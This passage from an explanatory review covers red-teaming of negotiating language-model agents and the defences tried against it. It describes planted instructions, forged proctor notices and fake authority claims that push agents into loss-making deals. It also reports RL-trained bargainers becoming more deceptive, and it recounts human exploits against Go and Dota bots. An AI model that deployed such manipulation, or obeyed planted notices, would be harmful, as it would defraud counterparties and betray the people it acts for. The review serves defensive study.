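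The outcome was the average number of payments to the manipulating business, out of a possible three. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the text. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically averaged fewer than one such payment, though the emergency message raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. Three weaker models, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business with the planted instructions. Another small model, Qwen3-14B, seemed hard to manipulate only because it rarely managed to pay any business.

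These texts were fixed in advance and not adapted to the models that resisted them. A search like the one by Wang, Politi and colleagues might have found a text that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested fixed bargaining tactics on 17 open-weight models. Compared with a cooperative counterpart, planted instructions raised agents' rate of breaking the benchmark's rules by 16 percentage points and reduced the benchmark's measure of "faithful success" by 12 points. False urgency and claims of authority made almost no difference, but very low offers reduced success by 7 points and refusing to make concessions reduced it by 9.

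Authority claims had a surprisingly weak effect, given that the red-teaming attackers often invoked proctors and auditors. One explanation is that the search had tuned the attackers' wording to each target. The forged notices also usually gave the target an explicit instruction, so they combined an authority claim with prompt injection.

### Exploiting agents without deceiving them

A business can exploit some of an assistant's weaknesses without saying anything false. In *Magentic Marketplace*, assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted planted text, took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

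Taking the first proposal does the customer no harm if all the offers are equally good, but it rewards a business for replying quickly with a worse offer. A search for manipulative language would not detect that strategy.

Customers did worse when their assistants had more businesses to choose from. In the larger restaurant market, with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100. Total customer utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early proposals from them.

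### Comparing agents with rational play

An agent can give away nearly all the available surplus without making a loss, so researchers need a stricter standard than the payoff from walking away to detect this. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, uses auctions, markets and public-goods games simple enough to calculate their Nash equilibria. It compares agents' results with those equilibria and tests the agents against rational and adversarial opponents. The agents conceded too much and were vulnerable to strategic pressure and *anchoring*, in which an extreme opening offer pulls the final price towards it. Many of their agreements were also inefficient, meaning a different outcome could have left both sides better off.

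Suppose two bidders in an auction both know that the item is worth 30 to each. If one plans to bid 15, the other can win with 16 and earn 14. The first bidder would then do better by bidding 17, and so on, until both bids are close to 30 and neither bidder earns much. An agent that bids 15 is therefore exploitable, even though it never risks a loss. In Wang, Politi and colleagues' auction, the attacker earned an average payoff of 12.2 against GPT-OSS-120B before any search, which suggests that bids were already far below the level this kind of competition would produce. The comparison is rough because those bidders did not know each other's values.

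Equilibrium analysis narrows down the outcome less in the project game, because the game has many equilibria. Any way of splitting the 100 is an equilibrium if neither player pays more than 70. A player who pays 70 gains nothing, but once the other player has committed exactly 30, no other contribution would earn more. One player paying the full 100 is not an equilibrium, because that player would do better by paying nothing.

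Language models also depart from theory when nobody is attacking them. According to standard theory, the better-informed side of a negotiation should capture most of the surplus. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found the opposite. It also found that better bargainers were more deceptive, including among agents the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to bargain. This fits the red-teaming results, in which a search that rewarded only profit produced forged notices.

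Conversation can also improve an agent's decisions. In *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024), every model except OpenAI's o1 missed the equilibrium of one game when the players could not talk. Results improved when they could negotiate for four rounds, which gave them more opportunity to work through the possible moves. Their opponents were not optimised to mislead them.

### Tests on newer models

More capable models generally negotiate better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates contracts between companies in a supply chain, found that they captured more surplus and were more reliable at avoiding contracts that were worse than no contract. Even so, strong recent models still bargain poorly in some tests. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4.1 buy a product from another agent. The benchmark scores the price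 $p$ by the share of the available surplus that the buyer captures:

$$\frac{r_b-p}{r_b-r_s}.$$

Here $r_b$ is the most the buyer would pay, and $r_s$ is the least the seller would accept. If the buyer would pay up to 100 and the seller would accept as little as 60, a price of 98 scores 0.05. All four models averaged close to zero, even against sellers who weren't trying to manipulate them. In about 90% of tasks, the three newer models followed a sensible negotiating process but still got a poor price.

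Manipulative sellers hardly changed these scores, but this isn't evidence that the models are robust, because the buyers' scores were already near the minimum. Any price above the buyer's limit also scores zero, so the measure can't distinguish a buyer who gives away the whole surplus from one who makes a loss. In a second task, arranging meetings, the agents scored higher against ordinary counterparts, which left room for their scores to fall. Manipulation lowered them substantially for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to deal with manipulative counterparts more often than the other models did.

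*Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 also tried to accept loss-making deals in simple price negotiations, even though it knew its own value or cost. Its opponents were other language models that had not been optimised to exploit it.

Specialised training can produce stronger bargainers than these general-purpose models. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a 31-billion-parameter seller scored 0.62 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.50 for GPT-5.6-Terra. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer scored 0.70 against a seller that begged for a sale, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. An attacker could use the same kind of training against one particular model, though neither of these agents was optimised that way. It is unclear whether anyone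 has run a profit-driven search against models released since mid-2026, so their worst-case losses are unknown.

### From small games to real commerce

Small games with fixed payoffs make mistakes easy to identify, but a game designed to expose mistakes gives little idea of how often they would happen in real trade.

One reason is that many of the forged notices were made to look as if they came from benchmark staff or evaluation software, which was plausible because the targets really were being evaluated. In a shop, the attacker would need a different story, such as a notice from the payment provider, and the target might have a reliable way to check it. The targets also worked from minimal prompts and could close a deal on their own. A company could require human approval or have ordinary software reject any sale below cost.

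Such a check is harder to write when the costs or benefits are uncertain. In the games, the agent receives its value or cost as a number, but a customer who hires a builder may not discover for months that the work was poor, and may never learn what a competitor would have charged. The customer's loss could be larger than in any of these games and much harder to detect.

Real attackers face legal risks, and repeated failed attempts may expose them. But they can practise privately on a copy of a public model and save the best message for the real target. They can also repeat a successful trick many times, and Huang and colleagues point out that losing money on one in 200 transactions would be serious for an agent with access to a bank account. Such tricks have already worked outside simulations, where journalists talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away stock.

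Two-party games also can't show how an attack spreads among many agents. In another Microsoft test, a single malicious message passed through more than 100 connected agents and circulated for over twelve minutes.

### Steering an opponent that learns

All the targets described so far had fixed models. Tseng and colleagues suggested that a Go program might be harder to exploit if it kept learning while adversaries probed it, but an opponent can also manipulate the learning. In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses its actions partly to influence what the other agent learns.

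*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects in each round. If both defect, each earns 1 that round. If only one defects, the defector earns about 4 and the cooperator about 0. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with about two billion parameters.

The victim updates its policy after every episode of 20 rounds, using the results of that episode. The shaper waits until the end of five episodes and then learns from its total reward,

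$$\bar J=\sum_{\tau=1}^{5\times 20} r^\tau,$$

where $r^\tau$ is its reward in round $\tau$. Because the victim learns four times before the last of these episodes, the total includes the later effects of the shaper's earlier moves. Cooperating in the first episode may cost the shaper something but still pay off if it teaches the victim to keep cooperating. Before each move, the shaper sees the previous round's actions and a count of every earlier outcome.

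When two ordinary learners played each other, both ended up defecting and each earned 1 a round. A trained shaper earned 3.96 against its victim, which earned 0.10. During training, the shaper first cooperated much less, then held its cooperation steady for a while to keep the victim cooperating, and finally reduced it until it defected almost all the time. An ordinary learner given a similar summary of past play did not achieve this, so the extra information alone can't explain the result.

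Shaping also worked in matching pennies, where the shaper won nearly every round, even though the victim could have broken even by choosing at random. The two outcomes that favoured the shaper, two heads and two tails, occurred equally often, so the victim was still varying its choice, but it must have done so in a way that the shaper could predict.

Shaping can benefit both players. In the stag hunt, two players earn the most if both hunt a stag, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. Ordinary learners mostly hunted hares and averaged 1.30 a round. With a shaper, both players learned to hunt the stag and averaged 3.96.

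These experiments used one small model, and each move was one of two words or letters. The victim saw only the previous round, which may have made it unusually easy to steer. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that free conversation could strengthen or weaken the effect. Their method does not work on a deployed model whose weights never change. They warn that it could matter for models that keep training on their own interactions, because an opponent could then influence the training without access to the model.

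## Experiments on hardening language-model agents

Developers can try to protect a language-model agent by rewriting its instructions, retraining the model, or leaving the model unchanged and using ordinary software to block bad deals. Researchers have tried all three, but they have rarely tested them against an attacker that adapts to the defence.

### Rules distilled from successful attacks

Wang, Politi and colleagues used the attacks from their profit-driven search to write new instructions for the targets. They kept each target's worst games, meaning those in which the attacker earned at least 25 of a possible 30 in the auction, or the target lost money in one of the other three games. The target model read transcripts of these games and summarised its recurring mistakes in a short list of notes. The researchers put the notes at the top of the target's prompt and changed nothing else.

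The table gives each target's average surplus in ultimatum bargaining, where an even split is worth 20 to each side and refusing is worth 0.

| Target | Original prompt | Prompt with rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 |

Average surplus also became positive in the graphics-processor and project games. In the auction, the attacker no longer earned 25 or more in any game, though an attacker earning 24 would still get an item worth 30 for 6.

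The hardened targets still bargained badly. Against the attacker's original prompt, they would have kept about 18 to 20, assuming every game ended in a deal. The confidence interval for Qwen3-32B's improvement has zero width, which suggests that it earned exactly 5 in every game, a 65–35 split. The rules stopped it from accepting a loss, but it still gave away most of the surplus.

All these results come from games against the attacker that produced the transcripts. They show that the rules work against the attacks they were written from, but not that the agent has become hard to exploit. Similarly, the passing patch in Go stopped the adversary it was written for but not the next one.

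Wang, Politi and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that most hardened targets continued to do well against newly optimised attackers, though a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and defence. This is encouraging, but they give no figures, so readers cannot tell how much the new attackers gained or in which games.

Huang and colleagues give a reason to expect gaps in any list of rules. An instruction such as "reject suspicious requests" covers the manipulation its writer can imagine, and few people would think of a buyer who cites a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that caps the price of beans at $2. Distilled rules are limited by what the search happened to find rather than by a person's imagination. Testing a target with distilled rules against the 30,000 Wikipedia-based tactics would show how far the rules generalise. Huang and colleagues announced in May 2026 that their next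 release would measure whether agents can resist such attacks, but it is unclear whether that release has appeared.

### Training towards an equilibrium

Retraining could in principle give an agent a sound policy instead of a list of warnings. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained models to maximise

$$J(\pi)=u(\pi)-\lambda_e e(\pi)-\lambda_c c(\pi)-\lambda_x x(\pi).$$

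Here $u$ is the agent's average payoff against ordinary training opponents, and $e$ is the amount by which adversarial opponents' earnings against it exceed a fair benchmark. $c$ measures harmful collusion, and $x$ measures harm beyond the agent's own payoff, such as failed negotiations. The weights $\lambda$ set the size of each penalty.

The experiments used two small models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-4B. The models first learned to imitate scripted players and then trained with reinforcement learning on the formula above. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an auction, Kuhn poker and two kinds of negotiation. In the simple negotiation, two players divide 10 units. In the harder one, they divide books, hats and balls that each player values differently. The table gives $e$ at each stage. Lower is better, but the values are not comparable between games.

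| Game | Model | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Simple negotiation | Gemma | 0.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| Simple negotiation | Qwen | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
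| Harder negotiation | Gemma | 0.063 | 6.031 | 0.141 |
| Harder negotiation | Qwen | 0.781 | 1.719 | 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0.000 |

Compared with the original models, the full training improved five of the ten pairs, worsened four and left one unchanged. (Another table in the paper gives different values for Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma, but they also show no change from the original model.)

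Arumugam and colleagues explain the failures partly by the imitation stage, in which models learned from cooperative players and became too accommodating. Their figures show that this stage worsened five pairs and improved four, although they write that it weakened the models in every game. They argue that reinforcement learning then helps if the game has an equilibrium that the model can learn and does not already play close to. In the simple negotiation, the original Gemma already demanded whatever the opponent's last demand left over, so training could only make it worse. In the harder negotiation, Qwen wrote more than a thousand tokens of reasoning before its final offer, which the software often had trouble finding in the text.

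Their explanation for the auction is less convincing. They state that no Nash equilibrium exists against an opponent that always bids high. But an equilibrium is a property of both players' policies, and every game with finitely many players and options has at least one. A best response to a fixed opponent also always exists. In this auction, the item is worth 2 or 4 to the agent and the highest possible bid is 3, so an agent with a value of 4 should bid 3 against an opponent that always bids 3, and split the item.

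The measure of exploitability is also narrow, because it relies on one or two scripted opponents per game, which also supplied the penalty during training. In Kuhn poker, one of them approximates equilibrium play and the other always bets. A score of zero means that these two gained nothing extra, so it doesn't establish the paper's claim that the agent plays the equilibrium. Exploitability would have been easy to calculate exactly in such a small game.

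The results also depend on when training stops. In Kuhn poker, where lower scores are better, Qwen scored zero after 75 training steps but 0.847 by the end of the run, worse than the original model. The table uses the 75-step version.

It is also unclear whether the penalties caused the improvements. The training algorithm plays a group of $n$ games and compares each game's reward with the group's average. If it subtracts the same penalty $P$ from every game, the penalty cancels out:

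$$(u_r-P)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(u_k-P)=u_r-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}u_k.$$

Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and write that they solved it by calculating the penalty separately for each game, but their printed algorithm calculates one penalty and subtracts it from every game in the group. That penalty cancels when the algorithm compares the games, even though it compares them round by round. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the gains came from ordinary training on payoffs. A comparison with a model trained on payoffs alone would have shown whether the penalty contributed, but the paper doesn't report one.

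### Does training for profit make an agent harder to fool?

An agent trained to bargain for profit might also learn to distrust its opponents. *Used Car Salesbots?* tested this by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for the share of the surplus it won. GPT-5.2 then read the negotiations and scored each side's honesty and credulity from 0 to 4.

The trained agents became much better at taking money from others. Trained buyers lowered the price by about 45% of the available surplus. Trained sellers raised it by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training algorithm. With the 47% increase, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers lost money. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers.

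When neither side knew the other's limit, trained buyers scored 0.11 points higher for credulity on a five-point scale than untrained ones, and the increase recurred in about ten separate training runs. Buyers trained in self-play scored 0.15 to 0.16 points higher, while sellers showed no clear change. These differences are small, and nobody had optimised the opponents to deceive, so the financial cost of the extra trust is unknown. But the results do not support the idea that a developer can make an agent safe by training it to be a tougher negotiator.

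In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), fine-tuning for honesty reduced how often a model lied, whereas 50 steps of online reinforcement learning had no clear effect. Honesty training protects the people and agents that a model deals with, but it doesn't protect the model from a dishonest opponent.

### Teaching an agent to refuse

Training an agent to refuse is easier than training it to bargain well. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) studied a game between two agents. One, the holder, has $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible. The other, the requester, has up to ten turns to persuade the holder to give money to a cause. The requester may appeal to emotion but may not lie or threaten.

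The researchers first weakened Qwen3-8B in a way that a company could by accident. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant is the persuader, as a company might do when building a fundraising assistant. The dialogues contained almost no refusals. As a holder, the original model gave away 12% of its money, while the fine-tuned model gave away 84%. Fine-tuning also raised the model's chance of giving something on the first turn from 14% to 71%.

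A developer could easily miss this change, because standard safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and nothing in this game is harmful. Sadab and colleagues suggest giving the agent about 20 plausible opening requests and recording how often it concedes. In their tournament of 15 agents, this concession rate predicted fairly well which agents would lose the most in their other games. The experiment doesn't prove that the missing refusals caused the collapse, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on similar dialogues that included refusals.

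They then trained the holder instead, using a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. It learned to imitate 842 replies by two of xAI's Grok models, taken from games in which the requester got nothing. The share it gave away fell from 95% to 1%. One of the two requesters in this test had learned from successful requesters, and it took 99% from the original holder but only 2% from the hardened one. This was not an adaptive attack, because that requester had not trained against the hardened holder.

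Sadab and colleagues argue that defenders should concentrate on the agent that holds the money. Across the tournament, the holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, and the requester's identity explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. But the requesters were ordinary models, not optimised against any particular holder. In Wang, Politi and colleagues' bargaining game, a better prompt alone more than tripled the attacker's surplus against GPT-OSS-120B. The tournament's figures for requesters are therefore a better guide to ordinary counterparts than to determined attackers.

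### Limits outside the model

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the trained agents' messages stayed bland and polite while their offers moved past the other side's limit. A filter for manipulative language would miss this, but a simple check on the price would catch it.

Huang and colleagues' coffee game, in which each bean is worth $4 to the seller, shows how such a check works. Suppose the selling agent can only propose a sale, and separate software completes it if

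$$P \ge 4q,$$

where $P$ is the total payment in dollars and $q$ is the number of beans handed over. An offer of the buyer's whole $30 for all ten beans fails because $4 \times 10 = 40$. The software rejects it whether the buyer cites a treaty, a rising sea or a fault in its wallet. With this check, even Qwen3-4B would never sell at a loss. The guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it does not depend on recognising them.

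It guarantees very little profit, though. The buyer could still get seven beans for $28.07, which would earn the seller 7 cents and the buyer $27.93, whereas a sale of five beans at $6 each would earn both sides $10. An attacker who learns where the floor is can aim just above it. In ultimatum bargaining, software that rejects any share below 30 would guarantee a surplus of at least zero, but an attacker could still take all the remaining surplus. The distilled prompt rules did better than these guaranteed minimums on average, though only barely for MiniMax-M2.5, and they guarantee nothing against a new attack. A developer can use the prompt rules and the software limits together.

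The floor also protects the seller only if it is based on the correct cost. If a forged price list leads the owner to enter a cost of $2, the software will approve a sale at $2.50 and the seller will lose $1.50 on every bean. If the agent can change the floor itself, an attacker only has to persuade it that the cost has fallen. The check must also count everything the agent gives away. A rule that checks only the quoted price per bean would allow a sale at $4 with three free beans added.

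A walk-away rule limits the length of the conversation instead of the price. For example, software could end a negotiation after a fixed number of turns or several offers below the floor. This gives an attacker less time to try different stories, but many of the forged notices in the red-teaming experiments needed only one or two messages.

Markets can build similar limits into their own systems, so that participants don't each have to add their own. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose this for Agent2Agent, a standard Google introduced for messages between agents run by different organisations. The standard specifies how messages travel but doesn't check whether a negotiation makes sense. They add software that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation, and corrects it if necessary, before the other agent receives it. One of their goals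 for a market is what economists call *individual rationality*, meaning that no party ends up worse off than with no deal.

Each condition had 30 trials with each of two models. Requiring the agents to follow a fixed sequence of offers and replies raised the success rate of negotiations from about 97% to 100% for one model and from 93% to 100% for the other. These gains are one and two extra successes, so they could easily be due to chance. Adding the checks made the outcomes less variable. The trials compared ways of organising a negotiation, not attackers, so they don't show how much protection the software gives.

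Market designers can also choose rules that make exploitation less profitable. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Whatever the others do, a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it. If the item is worth 30 to both the attacker and the target, and the target bids 30, an attacker who wins must pay 30 and earns nothing. But this protection depends on the target bidding its true value. In Albayaydh and Zhao's second-price auctions, one model did so in every trial and the other in only 3%. The rules also don't help a target that believes a fake notice limiting bids to 3.

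Software can discard a fake "proctor notice" from the other bidder if official announcements arrive through a separate channel or carry a digital signature. Agent2Agent already supports signed identity cards for agents. A signature proves where a claim came from, but a properly identified seller can still lie about its costs or the quality of its goods. Checking those claims requires evidence from someone else.

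### The cost of distrust

An agent that refuses every offer can't lose money in a negotiation, but it also misses every profitable deal. In Sadab and colleagues' game, the player holding the money gains nothing by giving it away, so refusing is always right. Their hardened model kept all its money in 98% of games, but this result doesn't show whether it would also refuse a profitable sale. *Used Car Salesbots?* studies negotiations in which a profitable deal is always possible, because the buyer's maximum price is always above the seller's minimum. The untrained models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of games. When one model trained by playing both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined surplus fell by up to 14% of what was available.

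A single average can conceal the difference between bargaining better and refusing more. If walking away is worth zero, then

$$\text{average surplus}=\text{share of games with a deal}\times\text{average surplus per deal}.$$

With the prompt rules, GPT-OSS-120B's average surplus was 7. It could have made a deal in every game and earned 7 each time, or split the surplus evenly in 35% of games and refused a deal in the rest. Wang, Politi and colleagues don't report how often the hardened targets made a deal, so either is possible. Refusing that often might be sensible against an attacker, but would lose sales if it continued with honest customers.

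A higher price floor involves the same trade-off. Suppose each buyer in the coffee game wants one bean, buyers' limits are spread evenly between $4 and $8, and every buyer is skilled enough to push the agent down to its floor $f$. The agent then earns an average of

$$(f-4)\times\frac{8-f}{4}$$

dollars per buyer. With a floor of $4, it sells to everyone and earns nothing. A floor of $5 turns away a quarter of the buyers and earns 75 cents on average, and a floor of $6 turns away half and earns $1. At $7 the average is back to 75 cents, because the agent now refuses three quarters of the buyers. Caution pays up to a point that depends on who the buyers are, so a developer can't find the right floor by testing the agent only against attackers.

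Some bargaining benchmarks already report how often agents reach a deal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) lists each buyer's deal rate beside a score that combines the price it obtained with how well the purchase matched what it wanted. In a market where either side could misrepresent the product, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.39 to 1.37, but made a deal in only 76% of negotiations, compared with 90% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are old models and the agents were not hardened, but the results show that agents can rank differently on the two measures.

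A test of a hardened agent could mix honest counterparts with attackers optimised against the new defence, without telling the agent which is which. Some honest offers should be worth accepting and others not. The developer could then compare the losses the defence prevents with the profitable deals it makes the agent miss.

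## Cases of people exploiting deployed systems

People have also exploited AI systems outside the laboratory, including a bot on a public Go server, OpenAI's video-game programs and a language model running a shop. These cases show that exploits can work against systems the attacker doesn't control, but not how common exploitation is, because few people write up failed attempts and anyone making money from an exploit has good reason to keep it secret.

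### Copying the ring attack by hand

The best-documented case comes from Go, where anyone can replay the game records. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the cyclic attack without help from a computer. On the KGS server he played JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was unconnected to the team and was the strongest bot there at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. With so few games, his true win rate could plausibly be from about 68% to nearly 100%.

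Pelrine also won when the bot started with three, five and nine extra stones on the board, a handicap stronger players offer to give weaker ones a chance. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with a nine-stone start would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, a setting at which even top professionals normally lose.

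In the game against KataGo at that setting, Pelrine had the small inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to complete its ring by filling the gap. KataGo went wrong only later, when it failed to defend. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122. By move 210 KataGo could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board, and it resigned. Throughout the game, Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to be decisive.

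The nine-stone game shows how much room for error the bot's misjudgement gives an attacker. The extra stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, which made the attack slightly harder to set up. His encirclement still had many weak points when he completed it at move 141, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones. It did neither, and by move 227 it had lost the group and resigned.

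The trained adversary leaves openings that KataGo does not use but another program might. According to an experienced Go player who has watched both the adversary and human attackers, the humans usually close such openings once they are winning. This may help explain why Pelrine could beat Leela Zero by hand when the adversary rarely could.

Players outside the team have since repeated the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's proprietary program FineArt. The team also made the adversary available on KGS for a month, where the attack also worked against other people's bots. Wang and colleagues list no win rates for these successes. These successes are good evidence that many programs share the weakness, but they don't show how reliably a typical player can exploit it.

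Training the adversary required a large computing budget and access to the victim's network, but to use the exploit, Pelrine needed only skill at Go, some game records and the chance to play the bot like anyone else. An attacker could similarly search for a weakness in a freely available system and then try it on a closed one.

The objection is still partly right. Go enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited its weakness before the adversary did. If no similar program is freely available, an attacker might have to find a weakness through ordinary play, which could take years. Copying the attack also became harder after KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training.

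### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In August 2017, OpenAI demonstrated a bot that played duels in the video game Dota 2. Each player controls a hero, while small creatures called *creeps* march from each side towards the enemy's defensive towers. A player wins a duel by killing the enemy hero twice or destroying a tower.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the company's Dota 2 bot beat Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0, and then Sumail, a leading player of duels, 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable, though he won two of three games against the previous day's version. At an event during The International, the game's annual championship, OpenAI let people try to beat the bot by any means. Players found three ways to beat it in more than 1,000 games.

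One exploit was to lure the bot's creeps away as they appeared. By doing this repeatedly, a player could end up with dozens of them chasing the player's hero around the map while the bot's tower gradually wore down and fell. Another was to buy two items that made the hero faster than the bot at the start, get an early kill, and use that lead to get a second.

The third method was to hit the bot three to five times in quick succession with a damaging spell at the start of the game. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed this, at a time when 58% of players were rated below 3,000. It took a lot of skill, so it may be closer to ordinary good play than to an exploit. Luring the creeps is more like the ring attack in Go, because it depends on the opponent failing to respond to a slow, visible threat. OpenAI does not say how many of the 1,000 games people won, so the success rate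 of these methods is unknown.

OpenAI had already fixed one weakness that week. A professional player, Pajkatt, had won one of his three games by buying a magic wand, which restores health, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played anyone with an early wand. OpenAI added this choice of items to the bot's training.

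OpenAI expected it could fix the three newer exploits in a similar way. Such a fix requires someone to find the weakness first, as with KataGo's ring positions. OpenAI acknowledged that it would need a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen for the full five-on-five game.

### Four days of public play against OpenAI Five

In the full game, each team of five tries to destroy the *Ancient*, the main structure in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five to play this game. The program learned by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. The researchers also randomized the heroes and the items the heroes bought, so that the program would meet a wider range of situations.

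In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OG had tried to exploit the program's weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. A short match against one team doesn't show how a program copes with thousands of different opponents, so OpenAI (2019) opened the program to the public for four days to find out how exploitable it was. OpenAI noted that its one-on-one bot had been vulnerable to clever strategies.

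The program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of the games. OpenAI counted as wins the 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, some of them before the main game had begun. Excluding all the abandoned games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117).

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that humans first beat the bot after 459 games. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes. ONE Esports reports allegations of cheating by human players. After 1,000 games, only three teams had beaten the bot.

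By the end, 29 teams had won a total of 42 games. One team had won ten in a row, and the other 28 had won 32 between them. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts ($0.5^{10} = 1/1024$), so this team had very probably found a way to beat the program more often than not.

According to ONE Esports, the players attacked along one of the map's three lanes while avoiding fights with the program's heroes. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps with them, so the players also stopped the enemy creeps from reaching their base. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and get away. The program was slow to defend its Ancient, and the players had bought items that let them destroy the Ancient quickly once they reached it.

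Attacking buildings while avoiding fights can be sensible against human opponents too, so the team may partly have been playing better Dota. The program's slow defence of its Ancient and its trouble with invisibility look more like specific weaknesses. The evidence that the team was exploiting the program would be clearer if the same team lost to opponents that OpenAI Five could beat, as the Go adversary loses to amateurs.

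OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, so teams faced a fixed opponent, as in the laboratory experiments, and could repeat whatever had worked. Players also shared ideas on Reddit and Discord. But they had much less practice than in the laboratory experiments. The ring-building Go adversary had more than 100 times as many practice games as all these teams combined.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. He said this gave the company more confidence that it could make future systems robust. The 115 players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, so winning evidently took skill, which supports his first claim.

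Four days of public play is too little evidence for his second claim. KataGo's weakness had persisted through years of public use. The Dota players also had fewer options than usual, because the program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. The 99.4% win rate is an average over thousands of teams, most of which had probably not prepared an exploit. The results of the team that won ten in a row are a better guide to how the program would do against a determined attacker.

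Brockman also identified a weakness that training couldn't fix. Some of the program's decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items, followed fixed rules that OpenAI had written. He thought the program could learn to deal with invisibility, but OpenAI had already announced that it was retiring the program from competition, and the training run ended the day after the public event. OpenAI therefore never publicly tested a version trained to counter the winning team's strategy.

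### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A modified version of Claude, called Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers through Slack. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money in its first phase, and employees talked Claudius into selling items, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

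For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent, Claudius, better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering an item. Anthropic also told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and considers this one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

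Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and stop Claudius from giving so much away. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop revenue.

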